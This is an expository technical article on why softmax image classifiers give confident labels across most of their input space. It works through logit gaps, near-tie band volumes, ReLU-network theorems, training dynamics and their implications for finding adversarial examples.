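# Why softmax classifiers are confident on most of their input space, and what this means for finding adversarial examples

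## What softmax confidence measures and what is being claimed

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or truck. It also returns a probability for each label, and these probabilities add up to 1. Most neural-network classifiers compute them with a formula called the softmax, and people commonly read the largest probability as the classifier's confidence. Trained networks often give confidence above 99% to pictures that they label wrongly, and sometimes to pure static.

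One geometric explanation of why softmax classifiers are confident on most of their input space skips a step and combines several claims that need different evidence. In this explanation, a classifier is unsure only where two classes are almost tied, and ties are rare in a space with thousands of dimensions. Nearly every input would therefore get a confident label, and a search for a misclassified input would almost always end in a confident mistake.

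### From pixels to probabilities

A digital image is a list of numbers. A 32-by-32 colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. After rescaling, each lies between 0 and 1, so the image is a point in a cube with 3,072 axes. This cube is the input space, the set of every possible input to the classifier. The 224-by-224 images common in work on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, need 150,528 axes. Photographs take up a tiny part of either cube, and a point drawn at random looks like television static.

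The network turns the point into K raw scores z_1, …, z_K, one per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

Suppose a classifier gives a picture the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for truck. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 0.4, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. The classifier labels the picture "cat" with 87.6% confidence. Adding 100 to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels in the division. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The most important difference is the logit gap, the highest logit minus the second highest, which is 2 here. If the dog logit rises to 4, the gap is zero and cat and dog get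 49.8% each.

With two classes the gap settles everything. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the larger exponential gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

so 90% confidence needs a gap of ln 9, about 2.2, and 99% needs ln 99, about 4.6. Every further nine costs another 2.3. With more classes the gap no longer fixes the confidence, but it still limits it. The two-class value is the most that a given gap allows. The least is 1/(1 + (K−1)e^(−gap)), which occurs when all the other classes tie for second place.

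| Logit gap | Two classes | Ten classes, at least | 1,000 classes, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73% | 23% | 0.3% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 50% | 0.9% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 92% | 9% |
| 6.9 | 99.9% | 99.1% | 50% |
| 9.1 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 90% |

The right-hand column is a worst case, but it shows that "nearly tied" has to be read more loosely when there are many classes.

The decision boundary is the surface where the two highest logits are equal. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, shows three classes in a plane, where the boundaries can meet in the pattern of a peace sign. It also shows four classes, two of which never share a boundary because wherever their logits are equal, another class has a higher one.

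*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) points out that the softmax flattens out quickly away from the boundary. At a gap of around 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the top probability to exactly 1, which is called saturation. Real photographs come close to it. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on making classifiers harder to copy through their outputs, reports a median confidence above 99.999% on CIFAR-10 evaluation images. The nine other classes together typically got less than one part in a million, which implies a gap of at least 14. But between 2.4% and 13.4% of inputs in the paper's three image collections had a gap below 1. All of these inputs were ordinary images, so the figures don't describe the rest of the cube.

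### What confidence leaves out

"Confidence" is the largest softmax probability. It does not by itself show whether the label is right, and it hides much of the information in the logits. For example, whether the largest logit leads the others by 20 or by 200, the confidence rounds to 100%. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) makes this point about attacks on classifiers, and adds that an attacker can drive two logits very high together. Logits of 50, 50 and 0 give two classes 50% each, which looks like doubt even though both logits are very high.

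Calibration is a different property, which a classifier has over a collection of inputs. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the pictures to which it gives 80% confidence, it labels about 80% correctly. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) notes in passing that neural networks tend to be poorly calibrated and overconfident. But a classifier could be perfectly calibrated on a collection of photographs and still give 99.9% confidence to static, because the static is not in the collection and has no correct label to check against.

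Softmax confidence can be high on strange inputs and still carry some information about whether an input is familiar. Pearce and colleagues tested how well low confidence identifies pictures from an unfamiliar dataset. The usual score is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture gets lower confidence than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing would score 50%, and softmax confidence scored between 75% and 99%, depending on the datasets and networks.

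### Three kinds of input, and where the debate began

An adversarial example is a correctly classified image x plus a small, deliberately chosen change that makes the classifier mislabel it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, set two conditions on the change δ: the top class for x + δ differs from the correct class of x, and the size of δ is at most some small ε. A common limit for CIFAR-10 lets each pixel value change by up to 8 on its 0–255 scale. Neither condition involves confidence, so a changed image can qualify whether the classifier gives the wrong class 51% or 99.99%.

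Other definitions of an adversarial example require the new label to differ from the classifier's original label, the true label of the original picture, or the true label of the altered picture. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), these definitions nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the change is small.

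A fooling image is an input that people do not recognise as anything but that a network assigns to some class with high confidence. It need not start from a photograph or stay near one. An out-of-distribution input is any input of a kind absent from the training data, whether or not anyone designed it to cause errors. It may be noise, or a clear picture from an unrelated dataset, such as a shirt shown to a network trained on handwritten digits.

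At the end of 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for people to see could make a network mislabel an image. Two papers followed in December 2014. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced the first images called "fooling images" and suggested that the part of input space a network assigns to a class may be far larger than the part its training examples occupy. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear behaviour of networks. They argued that these examples fill broad, continuous regions of input space, rejecting an earlier view that they lie in tiny pockets scattered through it like the rational numbers among the reals. More than a decade later, Salvatore and colleagues still find no consensus on why adversarial examples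 exist.

### The argument from ties, and the step it skips

The usual argument is that low confidence requires a near-tie between the top two logits. Exact ties satisfy one equation, so in a space of D dimensions they form a surface of D − 1 dimensions. This surface has no volume, just as a line across a square has no area, so a random point has zero probability of landing on it. By this argument, nearly every input gets a confident label.

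The statement about the surface holds under mild conditions. *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence* (2018) derives it for two-class classifiers by assuming that almost every point has a neighbourhood in which the label does not change. The statement is as true in two dimensions as in 3,072, so it does not depend on the input space being high-dimensional. It also covers only exact ties. A two-class classifier's confidence is below 90% wherever its two logits differ by less than 2.2, and those inputs fill a band of nonzero thickness around the surface, called the near-tie band.

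The band's thickness depends on how fast the gap grows with distance from a tie. The band extends 0.022 to either side if the gap grows by 100 per unit of distance, and 2.2 if it grows by 1 per unit, which is more than twice the length of the cube's edges.

Temperature scaling, a standard adjustment for poor calibration, divides every logit by a constant. Dividing by 10 changes no labels and leaves the tie surface in place, but a two-class classifier then needs an original logit gap of 22, instead of 2.2, to reach 90% confidence. Two classifiers can therefore have the same tie surface even if one is confident nearly everywhere and the other is unsure nearly everywhere. The volume of the low-confidence band has to be calculated, because it cannot be inferred from the surface having zero volume.

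*An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (Yousefzadeh, 2023) comes closest to formalizing the argument, and it includes the width of the low-confidence region around the decision boundaries. It analyzes the last layer of a network, where the logits are linear functions of learned features. There, the gap between two classes' logits equals the distance to the surface where they tie, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network's weights. Low confidence can therefore occur only near a boundary, and one can calculate how near. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, any point at least 5.07 units from every boundary has at least 90% confidence, in a feature space 110 units across.

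The paper is a rough preprint that still contains a note marking one of its passages as wrong, but the step from distance to confidence is simple enough to check by hand. A more serious limitation is that the paper measures distance between features, not between images. A network's earlier layers can greatly stretch or squeeze distances, so a band that is thin in feature space may be thick in image space.

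### Four claims that need different evidence

Even a correct figure for the band's volume would settle only part of what people take the argument to show. It helps to have a name for the set of all inputs that get a given class above some chosen confidence, and "confident region" will do. (Salvatore and colleagues call it a perceptual manifold and usually set the level at 90%.) The claims are then:

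1. Random inputs get confident labels.
2. From any starting point, one can reach a confident region of every class.
3. A confident region of some wrong class lies close to each real image.
4. Finding a point in such a region is cheap.

Whether random inputs get confident labels depends on how much of the input space, by volume, the classifier labels confidently. One can calculate this for simple classifiers and estimate it for trained networks by drawing many random inputs and counting. Neither method reveals much about individual classes. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 1,000 samples of random noise to a network trained on CIFAR-10. Among the samples where it gave some class a probability above 50%, it labeled almost half as frogs and none as airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships or trucks. A classifier could give "frog" 99% confidence on the whole cube except a sliver around the photographs.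 It would then satisfy the claim about random inputs, but we still wouldn't know whether anyone could get it to answer "truck".

To test whether every class is within reach, researchers start from noise or an unrelated picture and use an optimiser to change it step by step, raising the probability of a chosen class. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) uses optimisation because it finds points that random sampling would be unlikely to hit. A successful search is therefore weak evidence about the volume of the region it finds, because an optimiser can easily reach even a very small region if the slopes around it lead there.

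Two random points in the CIFAR-10 cube are typically about 23 units apart, while changing every pixel value by 8/255 moves an image at most 1.7 units. Researchers test the claim that adversarial examples lie close to real images by attacking photographs under a size limit, and some have tried to prove it from high-dimensional geometry. The proofs generally assume that images are spread fairly evenly over the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how photographs are spread and found that each class occupies an exponentially smaller share of the cube as resolution rises. Attacks still got easier with resolution, so dimension matters in some way, but they conclude that geometry alone may not explain it. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that adversarial examples arise when the boundary lies close to the data, whatever the dimension. Salvatore and colleagues argue nearly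 the opposite, that confident regions extend in so many directions that every image must be near one.

There is also a tradeoff between how close an adversarial example is to the original picture and how confident the classifier is in the wrong label. Logits change continuously as the picture changes, so any path from a correct label to a wrong one passes through a tie. A search that stops as soon as the label flips will therefore stop inside the near-tie band, even if that band occupies very little of the cube. Whether a search reaches a confident mistake depends on how far it continues past the tie and how quickly the logit gap grows there.

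A region can be nearby without being quick to find, so the difficulty of the search has to be measured separately. The measure is the number of gradient steps or classifier queries an attack needs, which depends heavily on the method. To get a fooling image for a chosen class, Nguyen and colleagues ran thousands of generations of simulated evolution on ImageNet. Goodfellow and colleagues needed only a handful of random starts with one gradient step each, but they used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes instead of a thousand.

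## How much of input space lies near a tie: the calculation

For a classifier simple enough to work out by hand, the near-tie band may fill most of the input cube or only a small part of it, depending on how widely the logit gap varies across the cube. The number of pixels affects the band's share of the cube only by changing that spread.

### A linear classifier on random pixels

Take two classes, and let the signed logit gap be a weighted sum of the pixel values:

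g(x) = w·x + b

Here w is a list of D weights, one per pixel value, and b is a constant. The classifier picks one class where g is positive and the other where it is negative. Its confidence is below 90% wherever |g| < δ, with δ = ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

The gap changes fastest along the direction of w, by ‖w‖ per unit of distance, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A point with gap g therefore lies |g|/‖w‖ from the tie surface. The tie surface is flat in this case, so the band is a slab of width 2δ/‖w‖.

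To find how much of the cube the slab fills, draw every pixel value uniformly between 0 and 1, so that probability and volume are the same thing. A uniform pixel value has variance 1/12, so g has variance ‖w‖²/12 and standard deviation s = ‖w‖/√12. With thousands of pixels, and no handful of weights much larger than the rest, g follows a normal distribution closely. Suppose also that the gap is centred, meaning that it is zero for the uniform mid-grey image at the centre of the cube. Then

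share of the cube in the band ≈ P(|Z| < δ/s) = P(|Z| < δ√12/‖w‖)

where Z is a standard normal variable.

For a CIFAR-sized image with weights of size 0.1, some positive and some negative, ‖w‖ is 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5 and s is 1.6. A gap of 2.2 is then 1.37 standard deviations, and a normal variable is farther than that from its mean 17% of the time. So 83% of the cube lies in the band, and the usual argument is badly wrong for this classifier.

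| Pixel values | Size of each weight | ‖w‖ | Spread of the gap, s | Inputs with ≥90% confidence | Inputs with ≥99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 17% | 0.4% |
| 3,072 | 0.5 | 27.7 | 8.0 | 78% | 57% |
| 150,528 | 0.1 | 38.8 | 11.2 | 84% | 68% |
| 150,528 | 0.014 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 17% | 0.4% |

The volume of a slab of a cube is an old problem. Marichal and Mossinghoff (2008), in *Slices, slabs, and sections of the unit hypercube*, trace it to the 1912 dissertation of the mathematician George Pólya, who was working on a question in statistical mechanics. For a centred gap in which every weight is nonzero, Pólya's exact answer is

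volume = (2/π) ∫₀^∞ (sin 2δx / x) · ∏ᵢ (sin wᵢx / wᵢx) dx

The integral also has a closed form, but it is a sum over 2^(D+1) patterns of plus and minus signs, so the normal approximation is more practical for images.

Exact bounds confirm that a high dimension does not by itself make the band small. Jeffrey Vaaler proved that a flat cut through the centre of the cube has a volume of at least 1, and Keith Ball proved that it has a volume of at most √2, whatever the dimension. *Maximal sections of the cube* (Vu, 2026) explains that when w has length 1, the volume of the central cut perpendicular to w equals the probability density of w·x at the centre. Ball's bound also covers cuts that miss the centre, so the band's share of the cube is never more than √2 times its width. For thin centred bands, the normal approximation gives 1.38 times the width, just under that limit. A centred band of width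 0.1 takes up between about 10% and 14% of the cube, whether the cube has 2 dimensions or 150,528.

The extreme cases help explain this. According to the survey *Extremal sections and projections of certain convex bodies* (2022), the cut is smallest when w points along a single axis and largest when it points equally along two. In both cases the classifier depends on at most two pixels, so adding a million others doesn't change the fraction of inputs near a tie.

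The centring assumption does matter. Static images all have almost the same average brightness, so their gaps scatter around the gap of the mid-grey image. If s stays at 1.6 but the mid-grey image has a gap of 5, the share of the cube with confidence above 90% rises from 17% to 96%, and nearly all of those inputs get the same label. This would fit the uneven labels that Goodfellow and colleagues got from noise, which was often classified as a frog and never as a truck. A large confident share can therefore come from a preference for one class, without any steepness.

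### What changes when images get larger

In the table, moving from 3,072 to 150,528 pixel values raises the confident share from 17% to 84%, but only because the example keeps each weight at 0.1, so that ‖w‖ grows with √D. If ‖w‖ stays at 5.5, the share stays at 17%, as the last row shows. The geometry does not determine whether ‖w‖ grows or stays fixed. Common initialisation methods scale a network's starting weights by roughly 1/√D so that the spread of its outputs does not depend on the number of inputs.

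The confident share can fall as the number of dimensions grows, even in a natural case. The CIFAR-sized classifier with weights of 0.5 can be adapted to 224-by-224 images, which have 49 times as many dimensions, by averaging each 7-by-7 block of pixels and then applying the old weights. On an enlarged copy of any small picture, the adapted classifier gives exactly the old answer. But averaging 49 independent pixels makes static seven times fainter, so the spread of the gap drops from 8 to 1.14, and the share of inputs with at least 90% confidence falls from 78% to about 5%.

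So the argument from ties needs a premise about weights, which dimension alone does not supply.

### Near the boundary and still confident

In high dimensions, nearly all points in the cube are much closer to the tie surface than to one another, which can make classifiers seem unsure nearly everywhere. The distance from a random point to the tie surface is |g|/‖w‖. For a centred gap, its root-mean-square value is 1/√12, or about 0.29, for any weights and in any dimension. If no small group of weights dominates, 99.7% of the cube lies within 0.87 units of the surface. Two random points, by contrast, are typically √(D/6) apart, which is 22.6 units for CIFAR-sized images and 158 for the larger ones.

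A classifier can be confident on an input that lies close to a tie because the logit gap is the distance to the tie multiplied by the slope, ‖w‖. At a distance of 0.29, a classifier with ‖w‖ = 5.5 has a gap of 1.6 and is 83% confident. With ‖w‖ = 27.7, the gap at the same distance is 8 and the confidence is 99.97%. The prediction is still easy to flip, since a change of 0.29 spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values shifts each one by about 1.3 levels on the 0–255 scale.

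Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found the same crowding near the decision boundary of a trained network. They generated points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and trained a network to tell which sphere a point came from. The network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but when they searched the inner sphere for errors, they found them at a mean distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

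The reason is that most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near the equator. Suppose a cap around the north pole covers 1% of the surface of a sphere of radius 1. In three dimensions, the cap starts 0.98 units above the plane of the equator. In 500 dimensions, it starts only 0.10 units above that plane, so most of the sphere is close to the cap. Gilmer and colleagues proved that no other set of errors covering the same share of the sphere is farther, on average, from points on the sphere.

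Points in such spaces are normally near a boundary, but their confidence also depends on the slope. Being near a boundary therefore doesn't put the typical point in the near-tie band.

### More than two classes

With K classes, an input lies near a tie when its two highest logits are close, and these tend to be closer when there are more classes. Suppose that across random inputs, each logit is an independent normal variable with the same mean and a standard deviation of 5.7. The difference between any two logits then has a standard deviation of 8, as in the second row of the earlier table.

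| Classes | Average gap between the top two, in standard deviations of a logit | Average gap | Inputs with a gap above 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 6.4 | 78% |
| 10 | 0.54 | 3.0 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 1.6 | 27% |

The last column overstates the share of confident inputs when there are more than two classes, because a gap of 2.2 guarantees 90% confidence only with two. If the other classes are close behind the runner-up, the gap may need to be 4.4 with ten classes and 9.1 with a thousand. So for a given slope, adding classes widens the region where confidence is below 90%.

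Near-ties among many classes are much rarer than near-ties between two. Inputs where m classes tie satisfy m − 1 equations, so they form a set of D − m + 1 dimensions. An input near that set must be close to it in m − 1 independent directions, so the share of such inputs is roughly proportional to the band's width raised to the power m − 1. In the ten-class example, 48% of inputs have their top two logits within 2.2 of each other, but only about one in six million has all ten logits within a range of 2.2.

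The number of equations matters here, and D again has almost no effect. The slice that nine equations cut through the centre of the cube has a volume between 1 and 2^(9/2) ≈ 22.6 for images of either size. Ball settled this case in 1989, and Vu has now proved the exact maximum for every combination of dimension and number of equations. To find such ties, Fort and colleagues gave their optimiser a target of equal probabilities for two, three or all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

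In a network's last layer, the logits are linear functions of the learned features. Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020) proved in *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering* that K classes divide this feature space into cones that meet at one point, provided that the space has at least K − 1 dimensions and the last layer has no bias terms. All the classes tie at that point, but farther out, most of the surface between cones separates only two classes. Confidence is high for feature vectors that are long and point towards the centre of their cone, and doubling a vector's length doubles every gap between logits.

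The table's weakest assumption is that the logits are independent. A trained network may give one class a much higher logit than the others on all static, which would keep the top two logits far apart regardless of the number of classes.

### Networks made of linear pieces

A ReLU network alternates linear layers with a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its logits are therefore linear within each of many small regions of the cube, with different weights in each. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) shows that the distance formula still applies within each region. An input with gap g lies |g|/‖∇g‖ from a tie, where ∇g is the local slope of the gap, as long as the region extends that far. The band is therefore thinner where the slope is steeper.

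For a thin band, the share of the cube is then a sum over all patches of the tie surface:

share ≈ sum of (area of patch) × 2δ / (slope at patch)

For a linear classifier the total area is at most √2. A network's tie surface can fold through the cube many times, so its area has no such limit. But more folding does not necessarily put more of the cube near a tie. If the gap rises and falls in straight lines between −20 and +20 across the cube, it is below 2.2 in size for 11% of the way whether it crosses zero once or a thousand times, because more crossings in the same distance require steeper slopes. As in the linear case, the share of the cube near a tie depends on how the gap's values are distributed over the cube.

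The slope varies across input space, which affects the estimate. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, trained a small network on three overlapping classes of points in a square and measured its slope at a million places. The slope was greatest near the decision boundary, at about 144. If image classifiers behave the same way, using the average slope over the whole space would overestimate the band's thickness.

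Guaranteed bounds on the slope are of little help for real networks. Multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a distance gives an upper bound on the slope everywhere. For ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, Khromov and Singh found that this bound was around 10^27 before training and, after training, about 40 orders of magnitude above the slopes they measured at photographs. For the trained network, the bound therefore guarantees only that the band is at least about 10^−40 times as thick as the measured slopes would imply.

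### Why training makes the gap steeper

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For a single image this is −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct class. With two classes and a gap m in favour of the correct one, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). It gets smaller as m grows but never reaches zero.

Suppose a linear classifier already labels every training image correctly, each with a gap of 2.2. Doubling w and b cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.012 without changing any predicted label or moving the tie surface. On the cube, it also raises the spread of the gap from 1.6 to 3.2, and the share of static classified with at least 90% confidence from 17% to 49%. The training set contains no static, so the classifier's increased confidence on it is a side effect.

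Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how far this goes. If a linear classifier can separate the training data, and nothing penalises large weights, then after t steps of gradient descent

w(t) = ŵ ln t + a much smaller remainder

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a gap of at least 1. The weights grow without limit, and the same holds for K classes. But the growth is slow. Doubling the gaps that the classifier has after a thousand steps takes about a million steps. The proof covers linear classifiers and some restricted cases of deeper networks.

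They also trained an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The size of its last layer's weights, measured like ‖w‖, rose from 13.6 after 50 passes through the data to 25.9 after 2,000. By then the network made no errors on the training set, but the weights kept growing, reaching 27.5 after 4,000 passes. Over the full run, the error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the loss on those images more than doubled. On the images it still got wrong, the gap in favour of the wrong class also grew.

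Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, had linked the same process to poor calibration. Once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further by becoming more confident. They found worse calibration in networks trained with less weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every update, but they did not claim that this was the cause. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, found that a 50-layer network trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 grew more confident on held-out images during training, whether or not it labelled them correctly. They compared it with networks trained with focal loss, which puts less emphasis on images already classified with confidence. The cross-entropy network's last-layer weights started out smaller than those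 of the other networks and overtook them at about the time its calibration got worse.

Larger last-layer weights don't necessarily make the gap steeper in pixel space, because earlier layers could shrink distances to compensate. Khromov and Singh directly measured the slope with respect to the input on a small benchmark of one-dimensional signals. During training, the largest slope at the training examples grew 63-fold in a narrow network and 40-fold in a very wide one. They confirmed the upward trend in ResNet50 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

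The slope grew similarly when they trained with squared error, which aims at fixed target values and so gives no reason to push weights towards infinity. Much of the steepening therefore probably comes from fitting the data, not from cross-entropy in particular. An untrained network is nearly flat, and giving different labels to examples that lie close together requires a steep gap whatever the loss. Cross-entropy also pushes towards larger gaps, and keeps doing so after the labels are right.

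In practice, the growth eventually stops. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) studies small networks trained on modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 31. It tracks the log-odds of the correct answer, which equal the logit gap when there are two classes. Standard code rounds part of the training signal to zero once the log-odds pass 16.6, so the paper first rewrites the loss to avoid this.

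The log-odds then levelled off at about 18 with weight decay but kept rising without it. The plateau comes from Adam, a common training algorithm that divides each gradient by its recent size plus a small constant ε. As the log-odds m grow, the gradients shrink in proportion to e^(−m), but Adam's steps stay about the same size until the gradients become smaller than ε. After that the steps shrink too, and weight decay can balance them. This happens near m = ln(1/ε), which is 18.4 for the usual ε of 10^−8. When Barron and colleagues varied ε, the plateau moved as the formula predicts.

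If an image classifier had a gap of 18 at a photograph, and the gap fell steadily on the way to the nearest tie, only the last 12% of that path would lie in the band.

### From slopes at photographs to the rest of the cube

That 12% describes a path starting at a photograph, but the share of the cube near a tie depends on gaps at random inputs. Estimating that share from the 12% would require assuming that a trained network is about as steep at random static as it is at photographs. Researchers have mostly measured slopes at real images and blends of them, which occupy a tiny part of the cube. Training applies the loss only to the training set.

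The assumption fails if we multiply any confident classifier's logits by a factor that equals 1 near photographs and drops smoothly to 0.01 elsewhere. The new network gives the same labels everywhere, and its confidence and slope at photographs are unchanged. But a gap of 18 on static shrinks to 0.18, which with two classes means 54% confidence. A factor that rises to 100 away from photographs would widen the gap instead. Theorems about ReLU networks constrain the gap far outside the cube, where pixel values go well beyond 0 and 1, but they don't fix its size inside.

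There is some evidence that logits also grow on unfamiliar inputs. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) reports that the overall size of a network's logits increases during training for both out-of-distribution and familiar examples. Size is only a rough guide to confidence, though, because two large logits can still be tied. There is also little theory on this question, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) lists how a network's slope changes during training as an open problem.

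The normal approximation is also unsafe for a deep network, because the network's gap isn't a sum of independent contributions from separate pixels. Its values on static could cluster tightly around one number or split into several groups. We can still estimate the confident share by drawing random inputs and counting the confident ones, which doesn't require knowing the slope, the area of the tie surface or the shape of the distribution. A thousand inputs give an estimate accurate to within about three percentage points, in any number of dimensions.

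## What has been proved about confidence far from the training data

The main theorem about confidence on unfamiliar inputs is about ReLU networks at points far outside the cube. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence as close to 100% as you like.

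### Why a ReLU network is linear in each region

The logits of a ReLU network are linear within each region because every hidden unit is either "on", passing on its weighted sum, or "off", passing on zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the layers collapse into one formula:

f(x) = Vx + a

Here V is a matrix with one row per class, and a is a list of K constants. Mathematicians call such a function affine because it includes these constants.

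The inputs that produce a given pattern form a polytope, a region with flat sides. Each hidden unit makes one flat cut, with its sum positive on one side, and the region is what remains after all the cuts. The region is therefore convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, so finitely many regions cover the space, and some of them extend to infinity. Convolutions, skip connections and the usual kinds of pooling fit the same description, so the theorem covers many standard image classifiers.

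### Why confidence tends to 100%

As α grows from 0, the points αx form a ray that starts at the black image, where every pixel value is 0, and passes through the input x at α = 1. The ray can't leave a region and return to it, because each region is convex and so contains every point between any two of its points. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

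In that last region, the logit of class k is

f_k(αx) = α(v_k·x) + a_k

where v_k is the k-th row of V. Each logit now changes at a constant rate, v_k·x. The class with the highest rate overtakes all the others, whatever the constants are, and its lead then grows without limit. Confidence therefore tends to 1.

Suppose the logits of the two leading classes in a ten-class network grow at rates of 0.30 and 0.25 as α increases, and the slower one starts 3 higher. The faster one overtakes it at α = 60. By about α = 242 the gap is 9.1, which guarantees 99.9% confidence. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 10 delays this until about α = 1,880 but can't prevent it.

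The proof requires the rows of V to be different from one another in every region. If two classes have the same row, the gap between their scores stays constant along the ray, and if those classes also have the two highest scores, confidence levels off below 1. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine this happening in a normally trained network unless its output is constant in that region. The output can be constant, because all the rows are zero wherever every unit in the last hidden layer is off. The theorem then fails only for rays that eventually stay in such a region.

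"Almost any" excludes rays along which the two highest rates are equal. For a given region and pair of classes, these rays satisfy (v_i − v_j)·x = 0, which describes a flat surface through the origin. There are finitely many regions and pairs, so a random x has zero probability of lying on any of these surfaces.

This is the argument from ties again, and it works at infinity. Within an unbounded region, the near-tie band keeps the same thickness while the space around it widens, so the band's share of inputs at distance R from the origin shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/R. But no input in the CIFAR-10 cube is more than about 55 units from the origin, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that is far enough, because it gives no value for α, which can differ from ray to ray.

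The theorem also doesn't determine which classes receive high confidence. If one class's row is the average of two other rows, its rate always lies between theirs, so it is never the single highest in that region. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a confident region of every class can be reached.

The theorem is more directly useful for inputs with no natural upper limit. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, predict the stage of a patient's disease from a brain scan and a date. They extend the theorem to cases where only the date grows. The scan then acts as an extra constant in the first layer, leaving a smaller ReLU network whose only input is the date. Their corollary omits a necessary condition, that the rows of this smaller network must also differ. For example, a network that ignores the date has the same confidence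 in every year. They report that predictions get close to the limit just a few years outside the training period.

### Logits that fade with distance

The softmax alone does not cause this behaviour. Hein and colleagues compare ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, which use the same softmax and the same cross-entropy loss but compute their logits from distances to the training examples x_l:

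f_k(x) = Σ_l c_kl · exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Each training example adds a positive or negative bump to every logit, and γ sets how narrow the bumps are. Far from all the examples, the bumps fade, so all K logits are close to zero and each class gets a probability of about 1/K.

Here the proof does supply a distance. Every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

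r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

where A is the largest total difference between two classes' bump heights. With ten classes, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, r must be at least 2.6/√γ. For γ = 1 that is 2.6 units. For γ = 0.01 it is 26 units, more than the typical distance between two random points in the CIFAR-10 cube. A network that is certain to be unsure at infinity could thus still be confident on static.

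Many recent networks replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape, and the proof does not automatically apply to them. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to reproduce x² between −3 and 3, then examined their outputs outside that range. The output of a network with sigmoid units, which are bounded, levelled off. The output of a GELU network kept growing almost linearly on both sides, as did the outputs of 14 of 15 GELU networks in a further test. These networks had one input and predicted a number, so the result only suggests that the logits of GELU classifiers also grow without limit.

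### Scaling static until the network is sure

To see how far out the effect starts, Hein and colleagues took 10,000 images of uniform static and multiplied each by the smallest α ≥ 1 that brought the network to 99.9% confidence. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST (handwritten digits) and residual networks for SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (with 100 classes). They then clipped the scaled images back into the cube by setting every value above 1 to 1, and counted how many still got more than 95% confidence. The two middle columns of the table below follow from the median α.

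| Training data | Median α | Pixel values clipped to 1 | Average brightness after clipping | Clipped images above 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 33% | 67% | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 96% | 98% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 88% | 94% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 90% | 95% | 99.8% |

The clipped images in the last column are not typical static, so they don't prove that these networks are confident almost everywhere in the cube. At α = 28.1, any pixel value that started above 0.036 becomes 1, so the SVHN images are nearly white. They lie about 6 units from a pure white image, compared with 32 units for ordinary static. Ordinary static of this size practically always has an average brightness between 48% and 52%, so random sampling would never produce the clipped images. The test therefore shows that these networks are confident on many very bright images, which together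 fill a negligible part of the cube.

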